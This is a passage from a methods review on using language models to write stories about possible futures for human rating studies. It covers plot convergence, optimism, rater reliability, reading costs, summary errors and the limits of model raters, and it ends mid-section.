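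Some claims about sameness go too far. Jiang and colleagues reported in 2025 that metaphors for time from 25 models fell into two groups, one about rivers and one about weaving. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers, but the answers also included dozens of rarer comparisons, such as a pickpocket and a glacier. They also showed that answers to the same prompt score as similar on the usual numerical measure even when their ideas differ. Between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs with different ideas exceeded the threshold that Jiang and colleagues treated as a sign of convergence. Pairs of answers in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so some real convergence probably remains. Thennal and Hatzel's result is less open to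 this objection because their human writers answered the same prompts.

### Stories in which nothing much changes

The repeated plots also tend to avoid change. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 50 stories for each of 236 countries in January 2025. The details varied by country, with fjords in Norwegian stories and olive trees in Palestinian ones, but nearly all the stories had the same plot. Someone lives in or returns to a small town where people have lost touch with their traditions, organises a festival or something similar, and brings the community back together. There is hardly any real conflict, and the town ends up much as it used to be.

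Rettberg and Wigers read only part of the collection closely, and the model they used is now old. Still, this habit would be a drawback in a generator of futures, because readers learn little about living under new institutions from a story in which an old way of life returns.

Simulated conversations are also unusually harmonious. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) had eight models play groups of people in chat rooms and compared the results with two collections of human chats. The simulated people were more cheerful and used fewer words of disagreement or negation. In a test with one small model, conversations among more than five agents became more positive as the group grew. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason before answering, came closest to the human tone.

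The models also invented an unrepresentative population. Farm workers and people in elementary occupations, such as cleaners and labourers, make up 40.2 per cent of the world's workers but at most 6.4 per cent of the roles that any model generated. Professionals make up 10.4 per cent of workers and between 26.6 and 62.2 per cent of the roles. A simulated town with this population would include few farm workers or labourers in its discussions of automation.

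Both collections of human conversations come from strangers paid to chat online, who had no shared town, budget or history to quarrel about. People deciding who gets the last flat would probably disagree more than these strangers did, so the gap could be larger in a simulation of politics.

*In the end, the story of climate change was one of hope* (Sommer and von Querfurth, 2024) examines 14 stories about climate change that the free version of ChatGPT wrote in March 2023. In 13 of them, people realize their mistake, adopt clean technology and restore the planet. The stories blame "humans" in general for the damage and never mention capitalism, economic growth or industrial farming. Governments, companies and activists appear only to solve the problem. When the researchers asked for five stories about climate justice in November 2023, the results did mention that poor communities suffer most,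 but the overall plot stayed the same.

Fourteen stories from a model that old prove little about current models, but the pattern is still worth checking for because it removes what raters most need to judge. If no character benefits from the old arrangement, no one loses anything when it ends, and the choice looks easy.

### What models write about 2050

The most direct evidence on futures comes from a master's thesis, *ChatGPT, describe the future in 2050* (Lantta, 2025), for which Lantta collected 108 descriptions of the year 2050 from ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. Lantta requested a possible future in a third of the prompts, a probable one in another third and a preferable one in the rest. He had planned to start a new chat for each description, but the answers were too similar, so he requested one future per chat and then asked three times for another. This produced more variety, although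 DeepSeek twice returned its previous answer unchanged.

Lantta was studying religion and what people treat as sacred without it, and he counted how many descriptions touched on each of six themes:

| Theme | Possible | Probable | Preferable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical use of technology | 72% | 86% | 83% |
| Secular humanism | 58% | 50% | 83% |
| Transhumanism, such as linked brains or space colonies | 69% | 67% | 50% |
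| Mindfulness and holistic health | 39% | 31% | 64% |
| Nature as sacred | 31% | 14% | 61% |
| Traditional culture and religion | 25% | 33% | 47% |

The word "religion" appeared in only three of the 108 descriptions, although billions of people will very likely still be religious in 2050. From reading the descriptions, Lantta judged most of them hopeful and some excessively so, but he gives no count. He contrasts them with earlier surveys in which young people in Finland and the United States were pessimistic about the world's future.

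Changing one adjective in the prompt had a large effect. Nature was sacred in 61 per cent of the preferable futures but only 14 per cent of the probable ones, and the probable futures included the most bleak scenarios. If a researcher asks for "a future" without saying which kind, the kind generated depends on the model.

In a study of forecasts rather than stories, *The Futures Too Bright*, Liu and Kirshner (2024) found that GPT-4 was too optimistic when it predicted how things would turn out for individual people. The bias shrank when they presented the same data as a prediction about something other than a person.

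Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models for the probability that a venture would succeed and, separately, the probability that it would fail. They computed

skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)),

and called a positive skew optimistic. Fourteen models had one, and two of Anthropic's larger models had a negative skew. But the formula is simply the sum of the two probabilities minus 100. A model that answers 60 and 50 gets a skew of 10 whether it has exaggerated the chance of success or the chance of failure. And a model that answers 70 and 30 when the true odds are even gets a skew of zero, although it is clearly too hopeful. The score shows that the models' probabilities don't add up, which is weak evidence of optimism.

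There is strong evidence, from many models, that generators repeat themselves. The evidence that they are optimistic about the future is limited to one reader's judgment of three models from early 2025, some related habits in fiction and chat, and an older study of forecasts. A researcher with a newer generator should measure its optimism before trying to correct it.

### Thirty versions of one story

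Suppose a researcher wants to know how people feel about the housing program in Kelm, the invented town, and has a model write 30 futures. In each, a newcomer distrusts the program, an old librarian shows her how things used to be, a street festival brings the neighbours together, and the council promises to listen. The names and streets differ. Raters give the futures an average of 4.2 out of 5.

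This looks like 30 pieces of evidence but is closer to one question asked 30 times. Survey researchers have a formula for a similar problem, in which members of the same household give similar answers. If ρ is the correlation between two futures' ratings that comes from their shared plot, then n futures are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 30 futures and ρ = 0.8, this gives 30 / 24.2, or 1.2. Even at ρ = 0.1, it gives only 7.7. Hiring more raters doesn't help, because they would only supply a more precise opinion of the festival story.

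A reward model trained on these ratings also can't separate the value of the housing program from that of the reconciliation at the end, because all 30 futures contain both. Suppose it gives *a* points for the program and *b* points for the reconciliation. The ratings determine only the sum, which might be 3. People might like the program and be indifferent to the reconciliation (*a* = 3, *b* = 0), or they might dislike the program and love reconciliations (*a* = −1, *b* = 4). Both versions fit the data perfectly, but a future in which the program makes a mistake and nobody listens would score 3 under the first and −1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues described the same ambiguity, but here the generator's habits cause it.

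The remedy is to break the link on purpose. The researcher has the model write about Kelm with the program and with ordinary landlords, and gives each version both kinds of ending. Invented average ratings might look like this:

| | Neighbours reconciled | Neighbours still divided |
|---|---|---|
| Program assigns homes | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Landlords let homes | 4.4 | 2.5 |

The program lowers the rating by 0.2 with one ending and 0.4 with the other, while the reconciliation raises it by about 2 points. People slightly dislike the program, and the original 4.2 mostly reflected approval of the festival. As with the flood story, separate evidence is needed to estimate how often the program would really lead to reconciliation.

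No study seems to have measured this damage with real raters and generated futures. The arithmetic depends only on plots affecting ratings and one plot dominating, and both are likely. Some repetition is harmless. If every future has a character called Mara, her name can't explain why people prefer one to another, though a rater who meets her in three stories may assume they are connected.

### Human stories have familiar plots too

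Human writers have some of these habits too. Heroines in television romances were returning to their small towns long before gpt-4o-mini wrote the same plot. Bian and colleagues counted occupations in a huge collection of books and found that professionals accounted for 52.2 per cent of the mentions, and farm and elementary workers for 1.7 per cent. The models seem to have picked up this distortion from human writing.

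Popular fiction can be formulaic. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 100 popular Chinese web novels using a list of 34 standard plot events. Six common kinds of episode each followed a set pattern in at least 60 per cent of the samples. Battles, for example, tend to run from an opening scene through a fight to victory or defeat. When the researchers had the model Doubao continue one passage five times, it used only two sequences of events, which differed in a single step. The researchers also claim that human writers vary the patterns more, but they cite other work for this and didn't measure it themselves.

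The comparisons with human writers suggest only that a model's stories are more repetitive as a set. A single human story may be no more original than a model's, and a reader who sees only one of each might well prefer the model's. Thennal and Hatzel compared each model with a crowd of forum members, and one person who wrote all 88 stories would surely have repeated themselves too. The crowd is the right comparison for a rating study, where the choice is between 30 stories from one generator and 30 from a group of people.

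Futures written by people can also be biased. If young people expect the worst for the world, a collection written by them might contain too few futures that go well. A researcher who wants to learn what people value therefore shouldn't aim to copy the human mix of plots. The collection should cover outcomes that differ in ways people might care about, including some that neither the model nor most human writers would think of first.

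### Remedies that change little

The easiest remedy to try is raising the temperature, which makes a model choose less likely words more often. Thennal and Hatzel tried values from 0.2 to 1.0 on three versions of OLMo. The version trained only to imitate examples wrote more varied stories at higher temperatures, but they still rarely resembled human ones. The versions also trained on preferences hardly changed. A related setting, which limits how many unlikely words the model may consider, had no consistent effect.

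Telling the model to avoid what it has already written works only slightly better. In another of their tests, each model was given all the earlier stories, including other models' stories, and had to write one as different as possible. Stories by the same model became somewhat less alike, but they remained much closer to other machine-written stories than to human ones. Asking for originality can also backfire. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which covers 105 models, found that prompts for something unusual mostly produced the most common unusual answer.

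Schaeffer and colleagues are more hopeful about prompting, which reliably increased the variety of the metaphors in their study. The teams may disagree partly because they measured different things. Comparing time to a glacier instead of a river takes one new idea, while a new plot needs a different conflict, different choices and a different ending. Schaeffer and colleagues are still right that a model can produce rarer ideas without retraining, since those ideas already appear now and then in its output.

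### Listing the outcomes before writing

A more promising approach is to separate choosing the outcome from writing the story, because models are bad at choosing at random. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports tests in which the prompt called for each option to be equally likely, yet more than 94 per cent of calls returned the same one. The same models could describe the full spread of options when asked.

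*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains a technique called verbalized sampling that makes use of this. The model lists several answers with a probability for each, and a program then draws one from the list. For the Kelm study, the researcher could adapt it as follows:

1. The model lists, in a single answer, 20 ways the housing program could turn out, stating who gains, who loses and how matters stand at the end.
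2. People merge duplicates and add outcomes that are missing.
3. A program assigns the same number of stories to each outcome. It ignores the model's probabilities, which would bring the favourites back.
4. The model writes each story in a fresh session with its outcome fixed in the prompt.
5. Someone checks that each story really ends as assigned.

The last step matters because models drift back to their habits, as GPT-4 did when it turned physical harm into anxiety. In Lantta's experience, several futures from one chat varied more than single futures from separate chats, which gives some support for listing. But he didn't measure the difference, and no study here tests the full procedure on long stories. The list is also limited to what the model and its editors can produce. Polyscene avoids the language model's habits by working through combinations of events, but it needs a formal model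 of the town.

### Borrowing variety from people and other models

Lists written by people can supply what a model leaves out, as the 50 impacts did for Barnett and colleagues. Their effect depends on which part of the story they control. Rettberg and Wigers in effect used a list of 236 countries, which changed the setting but not the plot. A list for futures should therefore specify conflicts and outcomes, such as a council that loses an election over the program and refuses to leave office.

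Nobody seems to have tested whether such lists make plots more varied. Bian and colleagues came closest. Their agents sounded less like one another when they played characters written by people than when they played characters invented by a model. But each agent also repeated itself more in most of the conversations, perhaps because it kept referring to details in its short biography.

Using several models adds some variety. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) measured the similarity of open-ended answers from 23 models in 13 languages, where 1 means identical. Similarity averaged 0.857 between answers from the same model and 0.750 between answers from different models. The human baseline was about 0.66, so switching models closes roughly half of the gap between a single model and that baseline. Story plots may gain less, since stories from all four of Hamilton and Mimno's models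 featured the same lighthouse.

Searching for unusual passages works but takes much more computation. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 write one story piece by piece, generating 100 candidates for each piece and keeping the highest-scoring one. The story was more interesting and scored 5.3 points higher than an ordinary attempt, but it took about 2,000 times as many calls to the model. In a finer measurement, with 100 alternative continuations at each point, it still scored 6.4 points below a human story from the same prompt.

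Researchers who can retrain a model have further options. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists methods that reward answers for being both good and rare, or that train the model on many valid answers to the same prompt. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that fine-tuning could bring a model's variety closer to a chosen target, whether the model started with too little variety or too much. Researchers generating futures would first have to choose the target, and there is no natural collection of futures to copy.

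Human authors are still the best source of varied plots, but paying them for hundreds of long stories costs far more than running a model. A sensible compromise is for people to write a few sentences of plot and for the model to fill in the rest. Xu and colleagues found that prompts which led people to write unusual stories tended to lead models to write them too, with a correlation of 0.48 for GPT-4 and 0.34 for Llama 3. The writers should have varied jobs, religions and politics, because similar people may well come up with similar plots.

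Whichever remedy researchers choose, they can check the result cheaply before paying any raters. Someone summarises each future in one sentence, leaving out names and places, and groups the summaries that describe the same plot. Schaeffer and colleagues use a measure that suits this, the effective number of ideas:

effective number = exp(−Σ s × ln s),

where s is each group's share of the total. If 24 of the 30 Kelm futures end with the festival and the other six are all different, there are seven plots, but the effective number is only 2.4. If the 30 were spread evenly over ten plots, it would be 10. A researcher who finds 2.4 should send the futures back to the generator, because no number of raters can make up for the missing plots.

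## How much raters can read, how far they agree and what it costs

A rater can read and judge a 300-word story in two or three minutes. A 10,000-word history of Kelm's housing program takes about forty minutes to read, and raters disagree so much that a researcher may need dozens of them for each future.

### Reading times and pay

Four studies give a rough idea of how much raters can read. Barnett and colleagues paid online workers to rate short stories in 2024 and again for their 2026 study. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs of stories by different language models. For *FABLES* (2024), Kim, Chang and colleagues hired readers to check machine-written summaries of novels.

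| Task for one person | Words read | Typical time | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate three pairs of stories (2024) | about 1,800 | 14 minutes | $3.25 |
| Rate six stories (2026) | about 2,050 | 11 minutes | $3 |
| Compare 60 pairs of stories (September 2026) | about 54,000 | 5.2 minutes per pair | $100 |
| Check five summaries of one novel (2024) | the summaries, with the novel to consult | 11 hours | $200 |

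The pay works out to $14 to $19 an hour. In the three story studies, people read roughly 130 to 190 words a minute, including the time they spent answering. Adults usually read silently at about 240 words a minute. At that speed, the 1,800 words of the 2024 study would take seven and a half minutes, leaving about 16 seconds for each of the 24 answers.

The 11 hours for a novel exclude reading time, which would have added more than six hours for a novel of average length, about 90,000 words. Kim and colleagues thought it infeasible to pay people to read whole books, so they found 14 people who had already read recent novels for pleasure. Researchers can't do this for generated futures, because nobody has read them before the study starts.

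### Attention and fatigue

Barnett and colleagues put absurd statements into the 2024 survey, such as a claim to live on sunlight alone, and asked raters how far they agreed, to catch people who weren't reading. They removed the 15 of 249 people (6 per cent) who failed at least two of these checks. In the 2026 study, 6 of 115 people failed. The 2024 raters all had at least 100 approved tasks and an approval rating of 95 or more, so a less selective study might lose more people.

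These checks catch people who click at random but not people who skim. A question about the story itself would catch more skimmers. In the Kelm study, for instance, the researcher could ask raters whether residents may refuse a home, and drop or separately analyse the ratings of anyone who answers incorrectly.

One of the seven students took a median of 108 seconds per pair, or about 500 words a minute even if the six answers took no time. The researchers kept this student's answers because the student was a trained reader, worked at a steady pace and influenced the overall results no more than slower readers did. These are fair reasons to think the student did not distort the averages, but they don't show that the student read the stories properly.

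The students had a week to read the equivalent of a short novel. Their pace stayed steady from the first pair to the last, and four of the seven reported no fatigue. Of the other three, one thought fatigue would have changed some answers and two said "maybe". A tired reader can keep the same pace while paying less attention, so a better test would be to repeat a few early pairs near the end and see whether people choose the same story. None of these studies shows how well readers sustain their attention over a single 10,000-word future.

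### How many raters a future needs

Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the futures. The rest comes from differences between raters and from chance. If r is the reliability of one person's ratings, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k people:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

In their 2026 paper, Barnett and colleagues report an average "inter-rater reliability score" of 0.07 for the 2024 ratings, with a range from 0.03 to 0.19. They don't name the statistic, so the score could describe the reliability of a single rater or of the average of all six.

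If the reliability of 0.07 describes a single rater, then 7% of the variation in ratings comes from the stories and 93% from the raters and chance. Averaging over six raters divides the 93 by six, to 15.5, so the reliability of the average is 7 / (7 + 15.5), or about 0.31. Reaching 0.8, a common target, would take about 53 raters per story. It would take about 129 at the low end of the reliability range and 17 at the high end.

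If 0.07 already describes the average of six raters, one person's reliability is only about 0.012, and the researcher would need about 319 raters.

The figure of 0.07 more likely describes one rater than the average of six. Most common agreement statistics describe individual raters, including the one the same paper uses for its experts' cost estimates. The paper's other data also support this reading. For the 2026 study, 109 people rated 18 of the stories, with about 36 ratings per story, and a language model's severity scores correlated with the average ratings at 0.794. In the long run, even a perfect model's scores should not correlate with noisy averages more strongly than the square root of the averages' reliability. That limit is 0.85 if 0.07 describes one rater, but only 0.56 if it describes the average of six. Eighteen stories are too few to be sure, and the limit could differ for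 this smaller set, so the figure of 53 still depends on assuming that 0.07 describes one rater.

Agreement this low is not unusual. In *Farsight* (2024), a study of a tool that helps developers foresee harms from their AI applications, three raters judged each of 895 harms. Their agreement averaged 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The seven students scored 0.070 on a similar scale, and pairs of students chose the same story 53.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

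Researchers need a reliability of 0.8 for each future if they want to say that one town is worse than another, but not if they want the average effect of a law over many stories. In the 2024 study, changes in severity within pairs had a standard deviation of 1.01. If all 702 answers were independent, the standard error of the average change would be about 0.04, small enough to detect the average fall of 0.38 even though each story is poorly measured.

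For training a reward model, it is usually better to collect a few ratings each of many futures than many ratings of a few, because errors in individual ratings partly cancel out when the model learns from many futures. The futures used to test the model need more ratings each, because noisy test ratings make a good model look worse than it is. Barnett and colleagues divided their ratings in roughly this way. They developed their model rater on 234 stories with six or seven ratings each, and tested it on the 18 stories with about 36 each.

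### Agreement scores that mislead

An agreement score can also be low when people hardly disagree. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) shows this with two versions of an example in which three people each label six items 1 or 0. In both versions, everyone agrees on four items and one person dissents on each of the other two, so average agreement is 88.89 per cent. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure that corrects for chance, is 0.24 when the majority labels one of the disputed items 0, but −0.06 when the majority labels every item 1. When nearly every label is the same, people would agree most of the time by chance, so even high agreement can produce a low alpha.

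The same thing happens with numbered scales when most ratings are close together. *KathaTrace* (2026), which had people rate illustrated stories, reports alphas near zero and attributes them to scores bunched at the positive end of the scale.

The severity ratings had a standard deviation of 1.08 on a five-point scale, so bunching probably isn't the main reason the agreement score was only 0.07. If nearly all of that variation is between people reading the same story, two raters of one story would typically differ by more than a point. Publishing the spread of ratings alongside the agreement score lets readers check for bunching.

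### Noise and real disagreement

The Spearman–Brown formula treats all disagreement as noise that averages out. Suppose half the raters give Kelm a 5 because everyone has a home, and the other half give it a 1 because wardens can move people by force. With 53 raters, the average will be very close to 3, and hiring more will make it more precise, even though no rater gave Kelm a 3.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) had three experts rate an AI system's responses about mental health. The reliability of one expert's ratings was 0.269 over all questions, but 0.087 on how well the responses handled boundaries and ethical disclaimers. Averaging the three experts raised the second figure to 0.223, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. But alpha for that question was −0.203, which is worse than chance, because when one expert gave a high score, the others tended to give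 low ones. The paper attributes this to different clinical schools of thought, and finds the most disagreement on the responses where the stakes were highest. Averaging the scores would have hidden that disagreement, which a developer most needed to know about.

The students' choices also show some stable differences in taste. When the study paired stories by reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, with stories by ordinary models, one student chose the reasoning model's story 80 per cent of the time and another 37 per cent. Someone choosing at random across 60 pairs would rarely fall outside 37 to 63 per cent, so the first student clearly had a preference. The students' written comments also differed in ways that fit this. One called a story convoluted, while another preferred the same story for its deeper characterisation. The researchers avoid sorting the seven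 students into types.

Comparing demographic groups may not reveal such differences. Barnett and colleagues found no significant differences in ratings by gender, race or age among their 109 raters. But only about 13 were Black and 13 Asian, so only a large difference by race would have shown up. Two people of the same age and race can also hold opposite views on whether a program should assign homes. A study of values should probably also ask raters about their politics, religion and housing history.

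The best way to separate noise from lasting disagreement is to have some people rate the same futures again after a week or two. Suppose the reliability of one rating is 0.07 and people's second ratings correlate with their first at 0.5. Then 7% of the variation comes from the futures, 43% comes from lasting differences between people, and 50% is noise. Some of the 43% would be strictness, since some people give low marks to everything. Researchers can separate strictness from values only if each person rates several futures, which shows whether that person marks down all towns or only the ones with wardens.

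None of this helps if the questions are unclear. Raters may disagree because they understand "severe" differently. In their scores, this looks like a difference in values, and it also persists when they rate again. Asking a few raters to explain their scores before the main study would catch the worst cases.

### A worked budget

At the 2024 rates, each session costs $3.25 and covers three pairs of stories. Having six people rate each of 117 pairs takes 234 sessions, or about $760. With 53 people per pair, it takes 2,067 sessions, or about $6,700. Neither figure includes the recruiting platform's fee.

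Long futures cost much more. A 10,000-word future takes 42 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. At $14 an hour, that costs $9.72 per reader, or about $515 for 53 readers.

| Futures | Raters for each | Paid to raters |
|---|---|---|
| 117 pairs of 300-word stories | 6 | $760 |
| 117 pairs of 300-word stories | 53 | $6,700 |
| 1 future of 10,000 words | 53 | $515 |
| 30 futures of 10,000 words | 53 | $15,500 |

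The last two rows cover only reading. At the students' pace of about 173 words a minute, which includes time spent answering questions, the single long future would cost about $715.

Generating text costs less than paying people to read it. In their 2026 study, Barnett and colleagues paid $60 to $180 for each run of rewriting and scoring stories with o3-mini. Even the smallest run began with 315 rewrites, three for each of 105 combinations of policies. Each rewrite and its score therefore cost at most 57 cents, and probably far less, because a run continues for many more rounds. If the price grows in proportion to length, 10,000 words would cost at most about $17. Scene-by-scene checking with ConWriter can use up to 13 times as many tokens as direct writing, which would raise this high estimate to about $220, less than half of what the readers cost. A stronger model may cost more per word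 than o3-mini did.

Human checking adds a little to the cost. Two people reading all 234 short stories would need about five hours each, or $140 at the raters' rate. One person might spend an hour reading a long future and checking the contradictions a program has flagged. Raters are therefore the largest expense in a study of written futures, by a wide margin if each future needs 53 of them.

Simulating an agent society, however, may cost more than paying people to read about the result. The price depends on the number of agents, the number of turns and the model, so any estimate has to start from an assumption. If each interaction cost a tenth of a cent, the five million interactions in *AgentSociety* would cost $5,000, about ten times as much as paying 53 people to read a 10,000-word account of the result.

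Each person who explores an interactive video world needs their own session, whereas a researcher generates a text once for all its readers. DreamX-World 1.0, for example, needs eight high-end graphics cards. If each rents for more than $1.75 an hour, together they cost more than a rater earning $14 an hour. Recording one walk through the world and showing it to everyone avoids this expense, but then raters can't choose where to go.

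### Ways to read less

The simplest way to save money is to write shorter futures. Fifty-three people can read a 300-word story for about $15. Short futures also contain few contradictions, but they leave no room for slow effects or for institutions that work differently on paper and in practice. A 300-word story about Kelm can describe the right to refuse a home or the wardens who ignore that right, but it hardly has room to describe both well enough for a reader to understand how the wardens came to ignore it.

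An excerpt keeps the detail of a long future, and a 1,000-word excerpt cuts the cost of reading by nine tenths, but the rating depends on which part people see. Raters who read the chapter in which Ines gets a good flat would form a different opinion of the town from those who read the chapter in which wardens move her neighbour. Choosing excerpts at random prevents the researcher from picking flattering ones, but a rater who reads the council's promise in the second chapter still won't know that the council breaks it in the sixth.

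Researchers can also divide a long future among raters, with each person reading one chapter. Each rater may then miss the events that matter most, and averaging the chapters' scores doesn't fix this. If nine chapters describe comfortable lives and one describes how the town got rid of its critics, the average will be high, but someone who had read all ten might give the whole town a 1. Giving each rater a page with the town's rules and earlier events would help, although that page is a summary and could also leave out something important.

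Summaries save the most reading, but they can contain errors. In *FABLES*, Kim and colleagues had five language models summarise 26 new novels, split the summaries into 3,158 claims, and had readers of the novels check each one. Readers judged 91 per cent of the claims from the best model, Claude 3 Opus, faithful to the book, compared with 69 to 78 per cent for the other models. Claude 3 Opus's summaries contained about 23 claims each, so on average two per summary were wrong, only partly right or impossible to verify.

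The most common errors concerned characters' circumstances and relationships, which matter a great deal when people judge a society. One summary said a character's father was pressuring him to join the family business, but in the novel the father bribes people to get him his dream job. A similar mistake in summarizing a story about Kelm could make help look like coercion.

The summaries also left out key events and themes. Even the two strongest models gave too much weight to the end of the book and too little to the beginning. In a rating study, this would make a happy ending count for more relative to the hardship that led to it.

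Newer models probably make fewer errors, but a researcher would still need to check their summaries. Automatic checking worked poorly in *FABLES*. The best method gave Claude 3 Opus the whole book and one claim at a time. It scored 58 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of false claims it caught with the share of flagged claims that were false. Half of the false claims contradicted the book only indirectly, so the checker could not just look for a sentence that proved them wrong.

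Human checking cost $40 per summary. Suppose a researcher pays that much to check a 450-word summary of a 10,000-word future, $10 more for the checker to read the future first, and about $23 for 53 people to read the summary. The total is $73, compared with $515 for all 53 to read the full future. The checker should look for omissions, such as who can change the rules, as well as errors.

It would be sensible to have a smaller group read the full text too. Ten such readers add about $97 per future. Ten ratings are too few to measure one future well, but 20 futures would give 200 ratings. If these readers consistently rate the towns lower than the summary readers do, the summaries are leaving out something people care about.

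### Using a model as the rater

Sometimes a study needs far more ratings than people could supply. Barnett and colleagues (2026) wanted to find good combinations of policies against three harms from AI in the news: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Laypeople had suggested 31 measures against manipulation alone. Each measure can be in force or not, which gives 2^31, or about 2.1 billion, combinations.

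The researchers used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution. For manipulation it worked like this:

1. The program starts with 201 random combinations of the 22 measures that experts considered feasible.
2. For each combination, o3-mini rewrites three stories as if those measures were law. A model rater then scores how much less severe and less widespread the harm has become.
3. The program adds points for public support and subtracts points for cost, using weights that the researchers choose.
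4. Combinations with high scores are more likely to become "parents". Two parents usually swap some of their measures, and each measure has a 3 per cent chance of switching on or off.
5. The program scores the new combinations and repeats the process until it stops finding better ones.

The first round alone produces 603 rewritten stories. Collecting 53 human ratings of each would cost about $16,000 at the 2026 rates, and many more rounds follow. A complete run with a model rater took a couple of days.

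The results depended heavily on the weights. The program chose an average of 11 measures when only the reduction in harm counted, but one or two when harm, cost and public support counted equally. When the researchers ignored cost, which also removed the experts' veto, two thirds of the results included at least one measure the experts considered legally or technically impossible. Repeated runs with the same weights often ended with different combinations that scored about equally well, so the method is better at producing a list of options to discuss than at finding a single best policy.

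The model rater was o3-mini, instructed to act as a panel of five judges, including a venture capitalist, a worried parent and a professor. The researchers then chose which judges' scores to use on each scale. On the 18 test stories, the resulting scores correlated with people's average ratings at 0.794 for severity, 0.707 for magnitude and 0.616 for plausibility.

Those are good correlations given how much people disagree. But with 18 stories, the true values could be from about 0.5 to 0.9 for severity and from 0.2 to 0.85 for plausibility. The stories covered only three harms, with six stories each, so a model could do fairly well by learning little more than that manipulation is worse than sensationalism, or that a harm looks milder once a law is in force.

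Scores can be highly correlated and still differ in level. When the researchers repeated the scoring with two Claude models, the scores were consistently lower than o3-mini's, although the change from original to rewrite did not differ significantly. The model rater also predicted average opinion less accurately for the stories that people disagreed about most, so it is least useful for futures that divide people.

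The search makes any errors in the model rater matter more. The winning combinations lowered the model's average severity rating by 1.19 to 1.76 points, depending on the weights, while people's ratings fell by only 0.38 under the labelling law. Several good measures may well achieve more than one, but a search for high scores will also favour combinations that the model happens to overrate. The researchers did not have people rate the winning rewrites, though rating three stories 53 times each costs only about $80.

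### Why agreement on familiar harms is not enough

The September study shows that a model rater's scores can agree with people's on one set of stories and be wrong on the next. The researchers built their rater from several Llama and Qwen models and tuned it on 97 stories that people had scored for psychological depth, which covers qualities such as empathy and authenticity. Its scores correlated with people's at 0.646 on those stories. The researchers then used it on the 60 new pairs.

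The seven students chose the reasoning model's story 55 per cent of the time, while the model rater gave it the higher total score in 59 of the 60 pairs. On the 20 pairs by two DeepSeek models, the students tended to prefer the ordinary model's story, but the model rater scored the reasoning model's story higher in 19. The model rater gave higher engagement scores to stories with shorter sentences, which the reasoning models tended to write.

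Using several model raters would not have exposed the problem. The researchers tried five versions, and all of them strongly favoured the reasoning models.

A consistent rater can pick the same side every time even if the difference is small, so 59 out of 60 doesn't prove that it found a large one. The correlation of 0.646 is also inflated, because the researchers chose the best version of the rater using the same stories. The students agreed so little with each other that there was hardly a shared human judgment to match. The DeepSeek pairs give the strongest reason for caution, because on them the rater and the majority of the students favored opposite sides.

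All of these were ordinary short stories, and a town where a program assigns the homes is much further from what a model rater has seen people judge. Earlier agreement can't show that the model would also match people on such an unusual case. A model rater could match people on all the common cases and still have learned the wrong moral theory, with the error appearing only in a case like the trolley problem. Detecting that error would require people's answers to the unusual case, which are what the study is meant to collect.

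Instructions written for familiar stories can also fail on strange ones. Barnett and colleagues told their model rater to give the lowest plausibility score to anything that "requires nonexistent tech/regulatory realities", and to compare each story with trends known in 2024. This was reasonable for stories about the news in 2029, but the same instructions would mark Kelm as implausible simply because nobody has built such a town. The researchers also told the model to treat labels that readers ignore as weak protection. This may be true, but the scores then partly reflect what the researchers already believed about labels.

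Model raters can still save money if people check their scores on the right futures. A researcher with 500 unfamiliar futures could pick 30 at random and collect 36 human ratings of each. If the futures are about 340 words long, this costs $540 at the 2026 rates. Comparing the human ratings with the model's scores for those 30 shows whether the model scores too low or too high on average. The researcher can then correct the average for the other 470 by that amount, though this won't correct the score of any single future. As with a reward model, people should also rate the futures that the model scores highest.

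### What a study should report

Readers can judge ratings only if they know how researchers collected them, but most papers leave out much of this information. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) listed 20 things a paper should report about human evaluation and checked 284 papers on language models that write long answers, dialogues or stories against the list. The median paper reported 7 of the 20, and none reported all of them.

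Nearly every paper named the qualities that people rated, and 77 per cent gave the number of raters, most often three. About half included the instructions. Twenty-nine per cent mentioned pay and 11 per cent mentioned an ethics review. Six per cent described attention checks or other ways of filtering out bad data, and 9 per cent gave a standard error, a standard deviation or a confidence interval. No paper calculated in advance how large a sample it needed. Mei and colleagues gave credit for any mention of an item, however brief, so actual practice is probably worse than this.

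They also warn against treating an agreement score as proof of quality, because the score reflects both real differences of opinion and unclear instructions. Their own paper is inconsistent about agreement on yes-or-no questions, giving 81 per cent in the methods section and 73 per cent in the paragraph they offer as a model for other papers.

Besides the items on their list, a study of generated futures should report the length of each future, the median reading time, and whether people read the full text, an excerpt or a summary. It should name the reliability statistic and say whether it describes one rater or an average, which would have settled the question about the 0.07. It should also show the spread of ratings for each future, so that readers can tell whether people disagreed about it or were indifferent to it. If a model supplied any ratings, the paper should say which ratings and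 how closely the model matched people on futures of the same kind.

Most of this fits in a paragraph. For an invented study of Kelm, it might read:

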